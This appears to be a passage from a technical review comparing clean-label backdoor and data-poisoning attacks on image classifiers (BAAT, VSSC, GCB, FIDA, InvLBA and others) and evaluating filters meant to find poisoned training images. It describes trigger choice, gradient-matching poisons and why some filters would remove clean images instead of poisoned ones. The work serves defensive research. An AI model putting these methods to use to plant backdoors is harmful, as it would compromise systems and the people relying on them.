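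### Limits of choosing a trigger by hand

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't optimise an attribute trigger. An attacker designing a pixel pattern can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect a surrogate model's loss, and improve the pattern step by step. A hi-top can't be turned into a curly hairstyle by equivalent small steps, so the attacker has to choose an attribute value by hand and test it. Among the four hairstyles Zhu and colleagues tried, the best and worst success rates differed by more than 12 points, which suggests that a better way of choosing could noticeably improve the success rate.

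This limit seems stricter for named hairstyles than for painting styles. Style-transfer programs are usually neural networks, so an attacker could in principle compute how changes to the style image affect a surrogate model and adjust the image to suit. It would be harder to keep the result looking like a painting that a person might have made. The attack would also lose one of BAAT's advantages, because it would need a surrogate.

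An attacker also needs an image editor that suits the task. HairCLIP and ArtFlow cover faces and everyday photographs, but the attacker would need some knowledge of the field to find suitable attributes for other kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues leave audio and text for future work.

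## Other attacks that use natural features as triggers

Other backdoor attacks have used flowers, sunglasses and eyebrows as triggers. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VSSC, which inserts a fitting object into each poisoned picture. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses a real accessory or object as the trigger. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents GCB, or "generative clean-image backdoor", which searches for features already in the training images. The attack in *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) redraws parts of a face.

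Three other attacks don't use natural features but are relevant to the comparison. The attack in *CSSBA* (Shen, Hou and Li, 2023), like BAAT, is supposed to be both sample-specific and clean-label. InvLBA, by Xiang and colleagues, and the attack in *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) spread their triggers through synthetic training images.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where the trigger comes from | Can somebody wear it or show it to a camera? |
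|---|---|---|---|
| BAAT | Images | An attribute chosen by hand and added by an image editor | Perhaps, for a hairstyle; untested |
| VSSC | Images and labels | An object suggested by a language model and added by an image editor | Yes, tested with real objects |
| Clean-label physical attack | Images | A real accessory or object that the poisoned images don't show | Yes, tested with real objects |
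| GCB | Labels | A feature already present in some images, found by a generator | Untested; a program edits each test image |
| FIDA | The model itself | A facial feature chosen by hand and drawn by a program | Perhaps, with make-up or glasses; untested |
| CSSBA | Images | Adversarial noise | Not known |
| InvLBA | Generated images | A computed change inside the image generator | Untested; a program edits each test image |
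| Data-Chain Backdoor | The image generator | Patterns and noise from earlier attacks | Untested; a program edits each test image |

### Inserted objects with false labels

To find a trigger for VSSC, the attacker gives a language model the names of the classes and asks for common objects that would look natural with them. An image-editing model inserts each candidate into a few pictures, and another model checks whether the object is there and suits the background. The attacker drops candidates that fail this check too often. The attacker then inserts the chosen object into the images to be poisoned and relabels those images as the target class. The object, such as a flower or harness, has a different shape, size and position in each picture, so the trigger is sample-specific.

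On photographs of 15 dog breeds with 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate against a ResNet-18 was 95.65% with a red flower as the trigger and 89.69% with a harness. BadNets reached 99.57% in the same test, so the flower has no advantage when the attacker can edit the image file. But when Wang and colleagues printed the triggered pictures and photographed the prints, BadNets fell to 0%, while VSSC succeeded 97.62% of the time. The percentages imply that this test used only 42 pictures, but 41 successes against none is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

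Wang and colleagues also took 100 photographs with each of four real objects: red flowers, harnesses, nuts and strawberries. With 5% of the training set poisoned, 59% to 68% of these photographs triggered the backdoor, depending on the object and the network. With 30% poisoned, 81% to 100% did. A network trained on artificial flowers therefore often responds to real ones, so it must have learned more than the traces left by the editing program.

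VSSC's drawback is that it uses false labels. A picture of another breed beside a flower, labelled "Maltese dog", fails a label check, although an inspector who knows little about dogs might let it through. False labels also let the attacker poison more images than a clean-label attacker could. With 15 classes of equal size, a clean-label attacker can poison at most 6.7% of the training set, so the tests at rates of 10% and above could not be repeated with clean labels. Even a 5% rate would require altering three quarters of one class.

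### Invisible changes that make a real accessory work

Dao and colleagues' attack keeps the labels correct and the trigger out of the training images. In their example, an employee wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for the chief executive whenever they wear a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker slightly alters some of the executive's training photographs, none of which show the sunglasses. The attacker also needs photographs of the employee wearing the sunglasses, but only to compute the alterations.

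The most successful method in their tests is called gradient matching. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that training would produce if the photographs of the employee in sunglasses carried the executive's name, and $g_{\text{poi}}$ the gradient from the altered photographs of the executive, correctly labelled. The attacker adjusts the alterations to minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{poi}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{poi}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

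which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. A training step on the altered photographs then changes the model in much the same way as a step on the falsely labelled ones would.

Dao and colleagues collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven accessories, and attacked a ResNet-50 already trained on other faces. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. They also tried to make an animal classifier mistake a cat for another animal when a tennis ball is in the picture. The table gives the range of attack success rates over five pairs of source and target class. The last row is a baseline in which the attacker adds unaltered photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses.

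| Trigger | Largest change to any pixel | 5% of target class poisoned | 10% of target class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 8/255 | 0% to 97.2% | 0% to 98.0% |
| Sunglasses | 16/255 | 85.0% to 99.4% | 97.8% to 100% |
| Tennis ball | 8/255 | 1.8% to 8.2% | 6.7% to 29.8% |
| Tennis ball | 16/255 | 5.3% to 13.4% | 10.3% to 36.3% |
| Sunglasses, real photographs | None | 0% to 35.0% | 0% to 81.5% |

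With the larger perturbation, a few dozen photographs were enough for a reliable attack on faces. These rates cover only photographs of one source person, whereas BAAT's cover everybody outside the target class, so the clean-label physical attack has the easier task. The larger perturbation also leaves visible artefacts. Dao and colleagues reduced these by penalising rough changes instead of only capping them. For one pair of people, this raised the success rate at the 8/255 setting from 51.9% to 97.8% and made the alterations harder to see.

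They attribute the poor results on animals to the tennis ball not hiding anything important. Sunglasses cover the eyes, which a face-recognition model depends on, but a ball next to a cat leaves the cat recognisable. The trigger's size alone doesn't determine how often the attack succeeds, though. In tests on two pairs of people, attacks using a face mask succeeded 93.7% of the time with the first pair and 58.5% with the second, while those using a fake beard succeeded 71.1% and 97.8% of the time.

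The baseline gives some evidence on whether a contributor could plant a backdoor by physically wearing the trigger in their own photographs, which the BAAT experiments left open. This never worked for four of the five pairs. In the fifth, the target person's ordinary glasses resemble the sunglasses, and the success rate was 26.21% even before the attacker added anything. But the baseline poisoned at most 10% of the target class and used a network that could already recognise faces well. A contributor who wore the same purple hairstyle in 80% of their photographs might do better.

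The altered photographs seem to work by carrying hidden features of the source person. To test this, Dao and colleagues removed every photograph of the source person from the training set and gave that person's name to the altered photographs of the target. They used stronger perturbations than in the main tests. A network trained on this set recognised the source person in 75% of real photographs and misidentified none of 200 strangers as that person.

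A real accessory can also set off the backdoor by accident. When volunteers other than the source person wore the sunglasses, the model classified them as the target 13.9% of the time. An extra term in the attacker's objective reduced this to 2.5%. With the fake beard as the trigger, about half of the source person's photographs with a similar-looking object also activated the backdoor, and the extra term hardly helped.

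### Relabelling pictures that already share a feature

GCB is designed for an annotator who can change labels but not images. The annotator picks a feature that some training pictures from many classes share, such as a background colour, and relabels those pictures as the target class, so that the model learns to associate the feature with that class. It is hard to choose a feature that the model will learn from few examples and that doesn't also identify a class.

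Xu and colleagues train an image generator with a switch $c$ that can be 0 or 1. The generator takes a picture $x$ with the label $y$ and produces one of two versions of it. One network penalises results that don't look like real pictures of that class. A second network, $Q$, tries to tell from the result which way the switch was set, and the generator learns to make this easy. Since the switch is set independently of the label, the generator has to find some variation within each class that is both realistic and easy to recognise. The attacker then uses $Q$ to score the real training images:

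$$s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 \mid x, y) - Q(c = 0 \mid x, y).$$

The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images from other classes. To use the backdoor later, the attacker passes a picture through the generator with the switch set to 1.

The training images and the test images thus contain slightly different triggers, one natural and one generated. If $\delta$ is the share of naturally triggered images that the model fails to put in the target class, and $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between the natural and generated images (the largest difference in probability that they give to any event), then

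$$\text{ASR} \ge 1 - \delta - \epsilon .$$

The attack is certain to succeed if the model learns the relabelled feature and the generator imitates that feature well, but the attacker can't use the bound to predict how well the generator will imitate it.

On CIFAR-10, relabelling 45 images (0.1% of the images from other classes, or 0.09% of the training set) gave an attack success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, about 50 relabelled images gave a success rate of only 45.9%, and about 250 gave 92.1%. Xu and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy fell by 0.2% on average at the lowest poisoning rate.

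When Xu and colleagues dropped the term for $Q$ and relabelled the darkest 1% of the images, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 42.9%, compared with 100% for the full method. This suggests that an attacker who picks a natural feature by hand, as BAAT's attacker has to, may get a much less effective trigger. However, people may have no name for the optimised trigger, so it isn't necessarily an attribute in the sense used for BAAT.

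GCB leaves the training images untouched, so no image-quality check can catch it there. But the labels are wrong, and a person who looked at the relabelled images would notice. The attacker also has to give the generator the true class of each test image, and is assumed to always know it in the tests.

### Tampering with a face model directly

FIDA has no poisoning rate because its attacker never alters the victim's training data. The attacker supplies an encoder, a network trained on unlabelled photographs to turn a face into a list of features. The victim freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on top of it with clean, labelled data.

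Before handing over the encoder, the attacker fine-tunes it on 24,939 faces. This moves the features of any face with the trigger towards those of ten reference pictures from the target class, while keeping the features of faces without the trigger unchanged. Another loss term makes the features of triggered faces change sharply when noise is added, because some detectors look for inputs whose features stay unusually stable under noise.

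The program draws each trigger to fit the face. In a test where the victim's classifier sorts faces by race, the attack success rate was 99.82% for thickened eyebrows, 98.71% for red lips, 96.07% for glasses and 81.86% for a beard. These figures seem to include faces that already belonged to the target class. Leaving out the term that ties the eyebrow trigger to the target class still gave a rate of 45.30%, which is probably close to what an encoder with no backdoor would score. Chen and colleagues also report a rate of 99.62% for eyebrows with the target class excluded, so that result hardly changes. The beard's rate without those faces is probably well below 81.86%.

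A separate face retrieval test has a proper baseline, the clean encoder. Given a face with the trigger, the clean encoder returned someone from the target group as the best match 11.67% of the time, compared with 55.83% for the tampered encoder. The fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 44 percentage points.

Make-up and glasses are easy to wear, but Chen and colleagues tested only digital triggers. When they simulated some camera effects, strong blur and JPEG compression greatly weakened the attack. VSSC's success with real objects doesn't carry over to FIDA, because a flower is a much larger feature than an eyebrow in a picture 64 pixels wide.

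### Was BAAT the first of its kind?

Zhu and colleagues present BAAT as the first effective sample-specific attack with clean labels. Their workshop paper, *BAAT*, dates from 2022, so it predates CSSBA, which its title calls "A Clean Label Sample-Specific Backdoor Attack" and which appeared at an image-processing conference in 2023. Their longer paper followed CSSBA in December 2023.

It is harder to judge whether CSSBA was an effective rival. *FFCBA* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups it with attacks that use adversarial noise as the trigger, and describes such attacks as unstable. The paper gives no success rate or poisoning rate for CSSBA, and neither figure could be established. Its description of CSSBA is only a clause long and may not be reliable in detail, because the paper lists CSSBA beside *Poison Frogs*, which has no trigger but which the paper calls a backdoor attack.

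Refool, a clean-label attack from 2020, predates BAAT. It adds a reflection to the image, as if the photograph had been taken through a window. Whether it counts as sample-specific depends on how much the reflections vary. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, its success rate averaged only 6.04% over six datasets, so it is weak evidence against the claim that BAAT was the first effective attack of this kind.

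BAAT is no longer the only method that keeps labels correct and varies the trigger from image to image. Lu and colleagues describe the noise that COMBAT adds as sample-specific, and they measured a 93.28% success rate for it on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the target class poisoned. *SSCL-BW* (2025) uses a trained network to put a different mark on each correctly labelled image, so that a dataset's owner can tell whether someone has trained on it. An attacker therefore doesn't need a natural feature to do both.

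Yin and colleagues argue that varying triggers work only if the triggers for one class produce similar features in the network, however much their pixels differ. They train their noise generator to gather the poisoned images around the centre of the class in feature space. Their argument fits the suggestion that BAAT's trigger is close to fixed in feature space.

### Poisoned images from a generator

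Developers who have few training pictures sometimes use an image generator to make more. For example, they request a golf ball and label the result "golf ball", so the label matches the content. An attacker who controls or runs the generator can therefore add a trigger to the images without mislabelling them.

InvLBA uses Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that works on a compressed representation of the picture. Partway through generation, the attacker changes the representation $z$ to

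$$z' = (1 + w)\,z + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the same for every picture. The attacker has computed them beforehand so that a surrogate model assigns the resulting images to the target class. The trigger is thus fixed inside the generator, though its effect on the pixels can differ between images.

With 20% of the target class poisoned, the average success rate over six small datasets was 71.74%. It ranged from 39.91% on 196 types of car to 98.27% on a reduced version of CIFAR-10, where the poisoned images made up 2% of the training set. Since the trigger fools a clean surrogate model, it might also fool some victim models trained without poisoned images. The main results don't include a success rate for an unpoisoned model, so it is uncertain how much the poisoning contributed.

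Xiang and colleagues also tested whether people notice the trigger. Twenty participants, briefed on what backdoor triggers usually look like, tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five. They chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

Existing clean-label attacks did worse on generated images than on photographs. COMBAT's average success rate, for example, fell from 22.70% to 7.86%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to generated images' higher "adversarial perturbation sensitivity", their term for a clean model's average confidence in the correct class after the attacker has added the trigger. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. On a dataset of pets, average confidence was nearly the same for photographs (0.29) and generated images (0.30), yet COMBAT's success rate dropped from 18.08% to 4.40%.

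In the Data-Chain Backdoor, the attacker trains an image generator on images of the target class that contain the trigger, then publishes it. A victim who downloads the generator and asks for that class receives images with the trigger in them. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images, using triggers from earlier attacks. U-COMBAT is their version of COMBAT, with one pattern for all images. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for a generator trained with the trigger in every image of the target class and for one trained with it in half of them. Lu and colleagues equate these with poisoning rates of 5% and 2.5%.

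| Trigger | All target-class pictures (5%) | Half of them (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| SIG (a fixed wave pattern) | 99.61% | 76.30% |
| Label-consistent attack | 72.19% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 63.29% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 75.03% | 63.51% |
| U-COMBAT | 79.80% | 65.22% |

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so an attacker would more likely fine-tune an existing one. Simply fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on images with COMBAT's trigger gave a success rate of 2.5%. The generator compresses images and smooths out fine detail, and it has trouble memorising noise that changes from image to image. Lu and colleagues averaged COMBAT's noise over many images into one smoother pattern and changed the fine-tuning procedure, which together raised the rate to 46.5%. Variation between images therefore makes the trigger harder to learn for both the generator and the classifier.

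An attribute might survive this process better than noise, because image generators are good at drawing hairstyles and painting styles, and smoothing would not remove them. Lu and colleagues did not test such a trigger. A victim might also become suspicious if every picture of one class looked like an oil painting.

### Which combinations have worked

The table gives the lowest poisoning rates that produced strong results, all as shares of the whole training set. The BAAT figure comes from the tests by Yang and colleagues. The sunglasses rate assumes ten classes of equal size.

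| Attack and test | Natural trigger | Correct labels | Trigger varies between images | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAT, CIFAR-100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.1% | 83.30% |
| Physical attack, sunglasses | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only at test time | about 0.5% | 85.0% to 99.4% |
| GCB, CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.09% | 98.5% |
| VSSC, dogs, edited images | Yes | No | Yes | 5% | 89.69% to 95.65% |
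| COMBAT, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | Yes | 2.5% | 93.28% |
| InvLBA, reduced CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | In the pixels | 2% | 98.27% |

Of these attacks, only BAAT has been shown to work with a natural trigger that appears, in varying form, in correctly labelled training images. The physical attack comes close, and is the only one that combines correct labels with a trigger people have worn in front of a camera. But it needs invisible perturbations computed for a known architecture, and it failed more than half the time when the trigger was a tennis ball.

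On CIFAR-10, GCB needed 45 falsely labelled images for a success rate of 98.5%, while BAAT reached 34.99% with 20 correctly labelled ones. The table doesn't show how much of this gap is due to the labels, because GCB's trigger is optimised and BAAT's is chosen by hand, and the number of poisoned images also differs. Measuring the effect of correct labels would require planting the same natural trigger in the same number of images, once with correct labels and once with false ones.

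## Defences that search the training data for poisoned images

Zhu and colleagues did not test BAAT against any defence that searches a training set for poisoned images, although they mention several in their review of earlier defences. The two tests they class as "sample-filtering" use STRIP and SCALE-UP, which screen the inputs to a trained model. No later paper seems to have tested BAAT against a training-data filter, so the effectiveness of these filters against it can only be inferred from how they work and from their results against other clean-label attacks.

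A filter can fail by leaving too many poisoned images in the training data, or by removing so many clean ones that the resulting classifier is useless. An attack can sometimes succeed even after a filter removes many of its poisoned images. BAAT had a success rate of 83.30% on CIFAR-100 with only 50 poisoned images, so removing 270 of the 320 edited photographs in the face experiment, leaving 50, might not be enough to stop it.

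### Comparing an image with its neighbours

Deep k-NN, a filter from 2020, uses a neural network to turn every training image into a list of features. For each image, it finds the $k$ images with the most similar features. If their most common label differs from the image's own, the filter removes the image.

Deep k-NN works if a poisoned image lies among images of another class. *Poison Frogs* and similar attacks produce such images, because they push the features of a correctly labelled image towards those of a test image from a different class. Han and colleagues tested deep k-NN against three attacks without triggers, each time with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and $k$ equal to the number of images per class. On average, it removed between 205 and 406 images, of which 19 to 219 were poisoned. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in 0% to 20% with deep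 k-NN.

Some of that improvement may not be due to the filter. In one setting, the filter found only 19 of the 500 poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 94.87% to 89.73%, although the filter had removed only 0.4% of the training set. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy by five points, so the models with and without the defence were probably trained differently.

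Han and colleagues give no results for deep k-NN against backdoors, but it would probably miss BAAT's images. With 400 photographs per person, $k$ would be 400 under the same rule. If the network groups photographs by hair, the nearest neighbours of any edited photograph will include the 319 others, all labelled "Tom". If it groups them by face, the neighbours will also be photographs of Tom. In both cases the labels agree, so the edited photograph stays in the training set.

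### Splitting each class in two

In activation clustering, the defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every image. The defender then splits the images in each class into two groups according to how similar their activations are, and flags the smaller group as poisoned. This assumes that the main division within the target class is between clean and poisoned images, and that the poisoned ones are in the minority.

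Both assumptions are reasonable for many dirty-label attacks. For example, a class labelled "dog" that also includes cats with a trigger contains two quite different kinds of picture. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 against seven dirty-label attacks with a single target class. The method found between 90% and 99.9% of the poisoned images in six of the attacks and none in the seventh, which lays a faint picture over the whole image.

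Three of those six attacks, WaNet, ISSBA and the input-aware attack, use sample-specific triggers. Activation clustering did not struggle with them in this test, although Abbasi and colleagues write that many older tools for cleaning datasets do. The false labels probably exposed the poisoned images, since a cat labelled as a dog stands out from real dogs whether or not its trigger matches those in the other poisoned images.

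Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images in the label-consistent attack, the only clean-label attack that Hou and colleagues tested. This is weak evidence that the method fails against clean-label attacks, because they poisoned 10% of the training set. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of that set, so a clean-label attacker would have had to alter every image of the target class, leaving no clean images in that class for the method to separate from the poisoned ones. The accuracy figures support this reading, since the backdoored model classified 84.24% of ordinary images correctly, about ten percentage points below a clean model, as one would expect if it had been trained without any normal images of one class.

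Han and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2026. They poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class (500 images) with Narcissus or with one of three versions of the Wicked Oddities attack, which puts a fixed trigger on images that are already hard to classify. The table shows benign accuracy followed by attack success rate, averaged over ten runs. SPECTRE, FLARE and SAGE are other filters.

| Defence | Narcissus | Hard images, corner patch | Hard images, faint overlay | Hard images, wave pattern |
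|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.21% / 91.20% | 94.67% / 89.70% | 94.71% / 93.83% | 94.51% / 93.72% |
| Activation clustering | 90.23% / 4.31% | 94.69% / 89.15% | 94.47% / 93.81% | 94.07% / 93.82% |
| SPECTRE | 90.45% / 12.35% | 94.25% / 89.59% | 94.28% / 56.08% | 94.00% / 76.13% |
| FLARE | 53.64% / 4.52% | 55.07% / 6.99% | 45.86% / 10.23% | 49.41% / 7.17% |
| SAGE | 92.81% / 13.10% | 94.94% / 27.20% | 94.67% / 46.20% | 94.01% / 34.00% |

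Activation clustering stopped Narcissus but lowered accuracy by five points, and it had no effect on the other three attacks. All four attacks use fixed patterns as triggers, so a fixed trigger doesn't guarantee that this filter will find a clean-label attack.

### When the poisoned images are the majority

BAAT could make activation clustering delete clean images instead of poisoned ones. Suppose the network's activations neatly separate Tom's 320 photographs edited to show purple hair from his 80 unedited ones. The filter deletes the smaller group, so it removes the 80 unedited photographs and keeps the 320 edited ones.

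The poisoned share of Tom's class would then rise from 80% to 100%. No training images would show Tom with his normal hair, so the model would be even more likely to rely on the trigger. It would probably also misclassify many ordinary photographs of Tom. These make up 5% of the test set, so overall accuracy could fall by up to five percentage points, which might alert the defender to a problem.

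The result depends on how much of the class the attacker edits. When Yang and colleagues tested BAAT, they poisoned 10% of the target class on CIFAR-100 and 40% on ImageNet. In both cases the poisoned images would be the smaller group, so the rule of removing the smaller group would remove them if the activations separated them from the clean images. In the original experiments, 80% of the class was edited, so the same rule would remove the clean images. A defender who doesn't know the poisoned share can't tell which case applies, but could look at thumbnails from each group before deleting anything, and it would be easy to see if the groups differed only in their hair.

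Nobody has checked whether the activations separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. The last hidden layer only has to recognise Tom, and it may respond in much the same way to his face and to purple hair. The largest difference within his class could then be something harmless, such as the direction he is facing.

Spectral signatures, another filter that works class by class, has the same weakness. It takes the features $h_i$ of all images in a class, subtracts their mean $\bar{h}$, and finds the direction $v$ (a vector of length one) in which they vary most. Each image gets the score

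$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h})^{\top} v\big)^2,$$

and the filter removes the images with the highest scores. The idea is that a group of poisoned images stretches the class in one direction and lies far out along it.

A short calculation shows what happens when the group is large. Let a share $q$ of the class be poisoned, and suppose that the clean and poisoned images form two tight groups a distance $d$ apart, with $v$ running from one to the other. The mean lies closer to the larger group, so the scores are

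$$s_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-q)^2 d^2, \qquad s_{\text{clean}} = q^2 d^2 .$$

When 10% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned images score 81 times as high as the clean ones, but when 80% is poisoned, the clean images score 16 times as high as the poisoned ones. The filter would again start with the 80 genuine photographs if it were applied to Tom's.

The method can be unreliable even when poisoned images are a small minority. Zeng and colleagues used it to choose the 100 least suspicious images in each CIFAR-10 class, with a tenth of the target class poisoned. A random choice of 100 images from that class would include about 10 poisoned ones. The filter included about 17 for the label-consistent attack and 13 for *Poison Frogs*, both worse than random, and 6 for Narcissus.

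SPECTRE is a refinement that estimates the mean and spread of each class in a way that a few outliers can't distort, then rescales the features to make small but unusual deviations easier to see. In Han and colleagues' tests, it did better than activation clustering against the faint overlay and the wave pattern, but still left attack success rates of 56% and 76%. The robust estimates are unlikely to help against BAAT at high poisoning rates, because they treat whatever most of the class has in common as normal, which in Tom's class would be purple hair.

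### Clustering the whole dataset

FLARE differs from these methods in two ways that matter for BAAT. It searches the whole dataset at once instead of one class at a time, and it chooses between clusters by how stable they are instead of how small.

To use FLARE, the defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data and passes every training image through it. Each hidden layer produces feature maps, grids of values that show where in the image the layer has detected something. FLARE puts these maps on a common scale, using averages the network stored during training, and takes the most unusual value from each map. The values from all the layers together describe the image. Hou and colleagues use every layer because they found that the depth at which poisoned and clean images separate varies with the attack.

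A standard algorithm then compresses the descriptions to a few dimensions, and another groups images that lie close together. In the later layers, images of each class tend to form their own cluster, which would interfere with the search. FLARE therefore drops the last layers one by one until the largest cluster is stable enough, and splits the dataset into two clusters.

To measure stability, FLARE gradually tightens the distance within which images count as neighbours. If $\lambda$ is one divided by that distance, the stability of a cluster $C$ is

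$$\kappa^{C} = \lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ is the level at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_{\text{end}}$ the level at which it breaks up. For example, a cluster that appears at a distance of 0.5 and holds together until 0.1 has a stability of $10 - 2 = 8$. One that appears at a distance of 1 and breaks up at 0.5 has a stability of only 1. FLARE flags the more stable cluster as poisoned, on the assumption that images with the same trigger share features that hold them tightly together.

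Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. Eight had a single target class, and the rest were versions of the same attacks with many target classes. FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of the 22 cases and 80.52% in the other, a version of WaNet. It wrongly flagged at most 0.27% of clean images. Once the model was trained, the search took three minutes.

The label-consistent attack was again the only clean-label method tested. FLARE found all of its poisoned images and flagged no clean ones, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. But if the whole target class was poisoned, removing the poisoned images left the model with no examples of that class to learn from, so a success rate of 0% was guaranteed. Hou and colleagues provided better evidence by varying the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% of the training set. FLARE found close to 100% of the poisoned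 images for every attack they tried, even at 2%, where a clean-label attacker alters only a fifth of the target class.

Han and colleagues got much worse results with FLARE. It cut the success rates of all four of their clean-label attacks to between 4.5% and 10.2%, but benign accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%, which is too low for practical use. The low success rates suggest that little was left of the backdoors, since a ten-class model with an accuracy of 50% and evenly spread mistakes would put about 5.6% of the images from other classes in the target class even without a backdoor.

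The filter must have thrown out a large part of the clean data, though Han and colleagues don't say how much. It may have classed the main cluster of clean images as the more stable of the two and discarded it. The attacks were also harder to find because only 1% of the training set was poisoned. FLARE also depends on a threshold for when a cluster counts as stable. When Hou and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.03 to 0.04, the share of clean images flagged in the label-consistent attack rose from 0% to 33.89%.

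In the face experiment, FLARE could flag the 320 edited photographs even though they make up most of Tom's class. It does not assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class, and would compare the edited photographs with all 7,680 others. Variation in BAAT's pixel changes would not necessarily prevent detection either. The changes also vary between images in WaNet, ISSBA and the input-aware attack, and FLARE found 98% to 100% of the poisoned images in the single-target versions of those attacks.

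Whether FLARE would work depends on how similar the network's features are across the edited photographs. If purple hair produces similar features on different people, as suggested earlier, these photographs may form the tight cluster that FLARE detects. Painting styles might be even easier to find, because repainting changes the texture of the whole picture and the early layers of a network respond strongly to texture. But hair covers a small part of many photographs and varies naturally, so the edited faces could remain scattered among the rest. FLARE's code is public, so an experiment could settle this quickly.

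### Starting from verified images

Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT to find the small set of clean images that many defences need. It is based on the idea that a model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because the attacker's changes make them unlike the images it was trained on.

In principle, META-SIFT looks for the division of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that makes this contrast as large as possible. If $B$ is the part used for training, the aim is to find

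$$B^{*} = \underset{B}{\arg\max} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D} \setminus B} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(B)}(x),\, y\big), \qquad \theta(B) = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, y\big).$$

The subset $B$ must contain the same number of images from each class. It must also contain at least half of the dataset, because Zeng and colleagues assume that most images are clean. Trying every possible division would take far too long, so they train a small second network that gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss, and adjust both networks together in a single pass through the data. They repeat this several times with different random settings, and randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images before scoring them. The images with the highest average weights form the clean set.

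META-SIFT selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images among them for each of the twelve attacks tested, including the label-consistent attack, Narcissus and *Poison Frogs*. It took about 500 seconds, compared with more than 5,000 for the methods that need a fully trained model. Larger sets are harder to keep free of poisoned images. On a dataset of German traffic signs with the Narcissus backdoor, precision remained high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data.

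META-SIFT is therefore better at finding some clean images than at finding all the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used it to remove poisoned images by discarding the 1,000 images with the lowest weights. Against attacks without triggers, this removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. This is a reason not to use META-SIFT this way, but it doesn't contradict the method's original results.

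BAAT's poisoned images are a small part of the dataset but most of the target class, so a subset selected as clean could still contain many of them. In the face experiment, selecting half the dataset means selecting 4,000 photographs, or 200 of each person. Only 80 of Tom's photographs are unedited, so at least 120 of the 200 selected for his class would be edited. A smaller set, such as 50 photographs of each person, would not have to include any edited photographs, but META-SIFT might still fill Tom's share with them. It gives low weights to images with high losses, and a model that quickly learns to associate purple hair with Tom will have higher losses on his unedited photographs.

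SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a small set of images that an expert has already checked, including some confirmed poisons. The default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE trains a network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It then compares every remaining training image with the 22 verified ones. If $z_i$ is the list of features for image $i$, and $g_j$ is 1 when verified image $j$ is poisoned and 0 when it is clean, the estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

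$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(z_i, z_j)}} .$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is at most 1, and $\tau$ is a number learned during training that controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5.

There are ten times as many clean images as poisoned ones in the verified set, so an image has to resemble the poisons considerably more closely before SAGE removes it. If it is equally similar to all 20 clean images and equally similar to both poisons, the gap in similarity has to be at least

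$$\frac{\ln 10}{\tau} .$$

Han and colleagues report $\tau$ values of about 13 and 3.5 in what seem to be the same settings. The gap has to be 0.18 with the larger value and 0.65 with the smaller one.

Against the three attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average and removed less than 2% of the training set. The attack success rate was never above 5%. When Han and colleagues chose the verified clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisoned images, and the success rate fell from 30% to 10%. This was a drop from six successes in 20 trials to two, which could easily be due to chance.

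SAGE was less successful against backdoors. It kept accuracy much higher than FLARE did, but attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. This is a large improvement on about 90%, though a backdoor that works a third of the time is still useful to an attacker.

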